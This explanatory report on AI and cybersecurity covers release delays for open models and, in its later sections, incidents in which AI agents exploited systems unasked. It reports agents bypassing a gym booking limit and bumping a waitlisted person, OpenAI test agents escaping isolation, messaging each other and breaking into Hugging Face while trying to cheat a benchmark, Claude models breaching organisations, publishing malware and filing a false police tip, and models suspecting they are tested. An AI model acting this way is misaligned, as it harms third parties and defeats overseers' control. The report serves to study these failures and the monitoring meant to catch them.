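Most of the companies in this dispute also have a financial interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for closed models and for security tools built on them, and Brockman's advice included a list of OpenAI products. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, and many people who run them buy Nvidia's chips. CAISI reported that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. Z.ai presumably gains a lot from a reputation for matching American models and giving its own away.

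None of this makes their arguments wrong. jyn, who pointed out Anthropic's financial motive, still thought its warning was correct. Their arguments also get some support from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI, which don't sell models and found much the same abilities, although CAISI belongs to a government competing with China.

### What a few months are worth

A short delay helps if defenders can finish their work before it ends. The figures from Landolt and colleagues' game suggest that a defender with Mythos Preview needs about 70 days to find a flaw and release a patch. If users then install it at the rates in the earlier example, the number of unpatched machines halves every two days for browsers, every seven days for office computers, and every 180 days for hospital devices. The table shows how many machines are still vulnerable when attackers get an equally good model.

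| Machines | After 2 weeks | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 100% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Office computers | 100% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Hospital devices | 100% | 82% | 58% |

The two-week delay Z.ai chose achieves nothing here because the patch isn't ready by then. A four-month delay protects nearly all the browsers and office computers. Waiting three more months would mainly help the hospital devices, and more than half of those would still be vulnerable. The 168-day delay recommended in the game falls between four and seven months, so the gap AISI measured is long enough to be useful.

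But the table covers only flaws that somebody patches. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch in November, and for those that are real, waiting has so far only postponed the danger.

Uren is therefore right that restriction can't last, but each new closed model starts a new delay before open models catch up. jyn reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% on ExploitBench by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and expects an open model as good as Astra by about September 2027. If the best closed models stay ahead and their developers keep vetting users, defenders can keep a lead of several months even though open models eventually match each closed one.

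Vetting may also make the gap longer. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. The security company Graphistry has suggested that Z.ai did this with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked about it. If Graphistry is right, a model that only vetted users can query should be harder to copy.

Delaying an open model is harder to arrange. Governments could ban GLM-5.3 now, but jyn expects copies would reappear on file-sharing sites and another laboratory would soon release something as good. A delay has to come before the release, and it ends when any capable developer decides not to wait. If Z.ai had waited four months, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek might have released a model first and taken the credit. Still, if the wait had proved unnecessary, Z.ai could have released the model later, whereas it can't take back a release that came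 too early.

A longer wait therefore seems sensible for any open model that is the first to reach a new level of ability, provided that small defenders can use it through a supervised service in the meantime. Once several comparable models are available to download, holding back another protects almost nobody. The hospital needs its patch installed either way. If the technician doesn't arrive until November, a release delay from April to August will have ended more than two months earlier.

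## AI agents that find and use exploits themselves

Vetting users and delaying the release of open models are ways to keep exploits from people who want to do harm. Neither helps much when an honest user's AI agent breaks into a system nobody asked it to touch. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems this way.

### Malicious users and unrequested exploits

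In some cases, a malicious user picks the target and the agent carries out the attack, as with the exploit_agent system that Google found in November. In unrequested exploitation, the user sets a legitimate task, and the agent exploits a flaw to get past an obstacle or take a shortcut.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test in which the security company Aikido simulated a gym's booking system and had Claude handle a member's bookings. The gym limited how far ahead members could book, but only its web pages enforced the limit, so a program could bypass it. Claude bypassed it in nine of ten runs. In two runs it also exploited a more serious flaw that let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. In one case it removed the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth place to third.

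Checking the member's identity would not have prevented this, and a filter for malicious requests would not have flagged anything. Vetting can make unrequested exploitation more likely, because approved users get models with looser safeguards. The useful precautions are to limit what the agent can reach, monitor what it does, and train it to stop when it cannot finish a task legitimately.

The number of honest users also affects the risk. If agents broke into a system unasked in one job out of 100,000, a million jobs would lead to about ten break-ins, even if every user meant well.

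### Why defenders need working exploits

The ability that makes these agents dangerous also helps people fix flaws. If an agent builds a picture that exploits Pixmill's missing check, the volunteers can use it to confirm that the flaw is real. After they add the check, they can open the picture again. If the exploit fails, the patch has closed at least that route. The agent can then try to get around the patch by altering the picture, which might reveal an incomplete fix like the one reported for RoguePlanet.

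A model that refuses to write exploits can still suggest a patch, but the volunteers would have less evidence that the patch works. A harmless crash is enough proof for many flaws, but for some, like the FreeBSD flaw, only a full exploit shows how serious they are.

Developers also need to know what a model can do before they release it, so they test it on hacking tasks with some safeguards turned off. Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

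### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 past flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the isolated test environment, gained control of parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. They used several zero-days, some in software that OpenAI ran and some in Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

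At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. The known damage was limited, but the agents had enough access to do much more.

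The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. But some had read that the benchmark also checked how a model got its answer, and they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores.

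The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to exchange messages. One agent recognised in its written reasoning that the next step was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Others declined to take part. Testing one agent by itself would not have revealed how agents could influence each other.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | an agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
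| 26 May | an agent reaches the internet without permission |
| late May | an OpenAI team sees some of this activity, but the warning does not reach the people who later handle the incident |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage the agents caused, without recognising the wider problem |
| 11 July | agents use zero-days against Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
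| 19 July | an OpenAI security alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's decisive alert came 68 days after the first message and eight days after the first zero-day attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them.

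OpenAI reported the zero-day in the software it hosted to the vendor and gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). OpenAI has since isolated risky work more strictly, and it monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also now rewards models in training for stopping when a task is impossible.

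OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the monitor may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Anthropic's break-ins without zero-days

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations in six of those runs. Weak passwords and other basic weaknesses were enough to get in, so the models did not need a zero-day.

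In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them all on 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad.

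Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so in July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. The false instructions explain much of the behaviour but not all of it, because Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. When Anthropic later edited a Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still attacked. By September Anthropic was calling the actions misaligned, though it noted that Claude had kept to its assigned exercise and had not hidden evidence or worked with other agents.

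McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a less alarming view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, arguing that these were failures of containment and that ordinary security measures still decide the outcome. This is persuasive for Anthropic's cases, where better passwords would have stopped some of the attacks, but less so for Hugging Face, which could not install patches for zero-days. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, stressed in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that nobody had specifically authorised the actions, and rated the incidents Level 2 on its scale for loss of control over AI.

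### The October report

The July cases began with an instruction to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is about milder behaviour, much of it in ordinary work such as searching the web, collecting data or filling in forms. It describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
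- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

The server belonged to a university, and other cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It called the server flaw "basic", so the flaw was probably not a zero-day like those OpenAI's agents used. The other three kinds of action mostly involved misusing a website or service rather than exploiting a software flaw.

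In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Even an otherwise harmless false tip can waste an investigator's time, and a classifier that looks for exploits might not detect it.

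In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. According to PyTorchKR's summary of the report (2026), clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but people give agents vague tasks every day.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the new tools blocked every case in the October report. As with OpenAI's monitor, success on known cases is only a first test. Rijo adds that Anthropic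 did not publish how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs.

The October cases and the gym simulation show that agents sometimes exploit flaws during ordinary tasks. In September Anthropic had thought such misbehaviour unlikely when nobody tells Claude to attack anything, and that may be right for serious break-ins.

### What the rates can and cannot predict

Anthropic has since tested newer models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, after deliberately removing some of its barriers. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

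Other measurements differ widely. In August, AISI reported on a hacking test in which it deliberately left internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer provides internet access by default. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored.

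| Setting | Model | How often it went too far |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated gym | Opus 4.6 | 9 of 10 runs |
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39% of scenarios |
| AISI's test with internet access | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Monitored responses | Mythos 5.1 | under 0.01% of responses |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in that test. It does not mean that 3.1% of real jobs will go wrong, because testers removed barriers that a careful company would keep and chose scenarios that offered an opportunity to misbehave. Most real jobs offer no such opportunity, but some last much longer than a test and give an agent more chances. The 0.01% figure can understate the risk per job, because it is a share of responses and one job can contain hundreds of them.

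Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure underestimates the rate in real use. Suspicion can also make real use more dangerous, because Mythos 5 treated real systems carelessly when it mistook them for part of an exercise.

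### The European inquiry

The European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

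As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If they do not, the Act may do little about a model that breaks into a European company before it goes on sale.

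Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic's October disclosure had led the White House to impose a reporting requirement.

### Which defensive work needs a live network

Defenders looking for flaws in software they can copy would lose little if agents that can find and use exploits were kept off live networks. Pixmill's volunteers can test every exploit and every patch on a machine that isn't connected to anyone else's. Anthropic's partners could do most of their work on open-source code the same way.

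The loss is larger when the question is about a real network. A copy of the hospital's software would not reveal a weak password on one of its servers or a missed update on a scanner, and attackers often get in through such flaws. Staff responding to a break-in may also need an agent to examine live machines quickly, because the attacker's agents can act without approval.

A rough calculation shows why good behaviour and monitoring may still not be enough for routine use. Suppose defenders run 1,000 jobs on live networks, the agent tries to go beyond its task in 3.1% of them, and a monitor stops 99% of those attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

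1 − (1 − 0.031 × 0.01)^1000 ≈ 27%

At 39%, it would be about 98%. Neither rate predicts what would happen in real jobs, but even a small rate matters when many people run agents. A successful attempt might only let an agent read a file it shouldn't, or it might shut down a hospital's scanner.

For most defensive work, it therefore makes sense to let the agent build the exploit on an isolated copy and have a person decide whether to run it anywhere else. The hospital could use a simple program, rather than an agent free to choose its own targets, to check which machines lack the patch. Authorised break-in tests would remain an exception, with a fixed list of machines, temporary credentials and someone ready to stop the agent. These limits would make some tests slower and less realistic, but that seems acceptable while developers still take weeks or months to notice some of their own agents'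 break-ins.

Isolated agents also need monitoring, because OpenAI's agents used zero-days to escape an environment that the company had tested and believed to be secure. An agent that can find flaws in Pixmill may also find them in the software that confines it.
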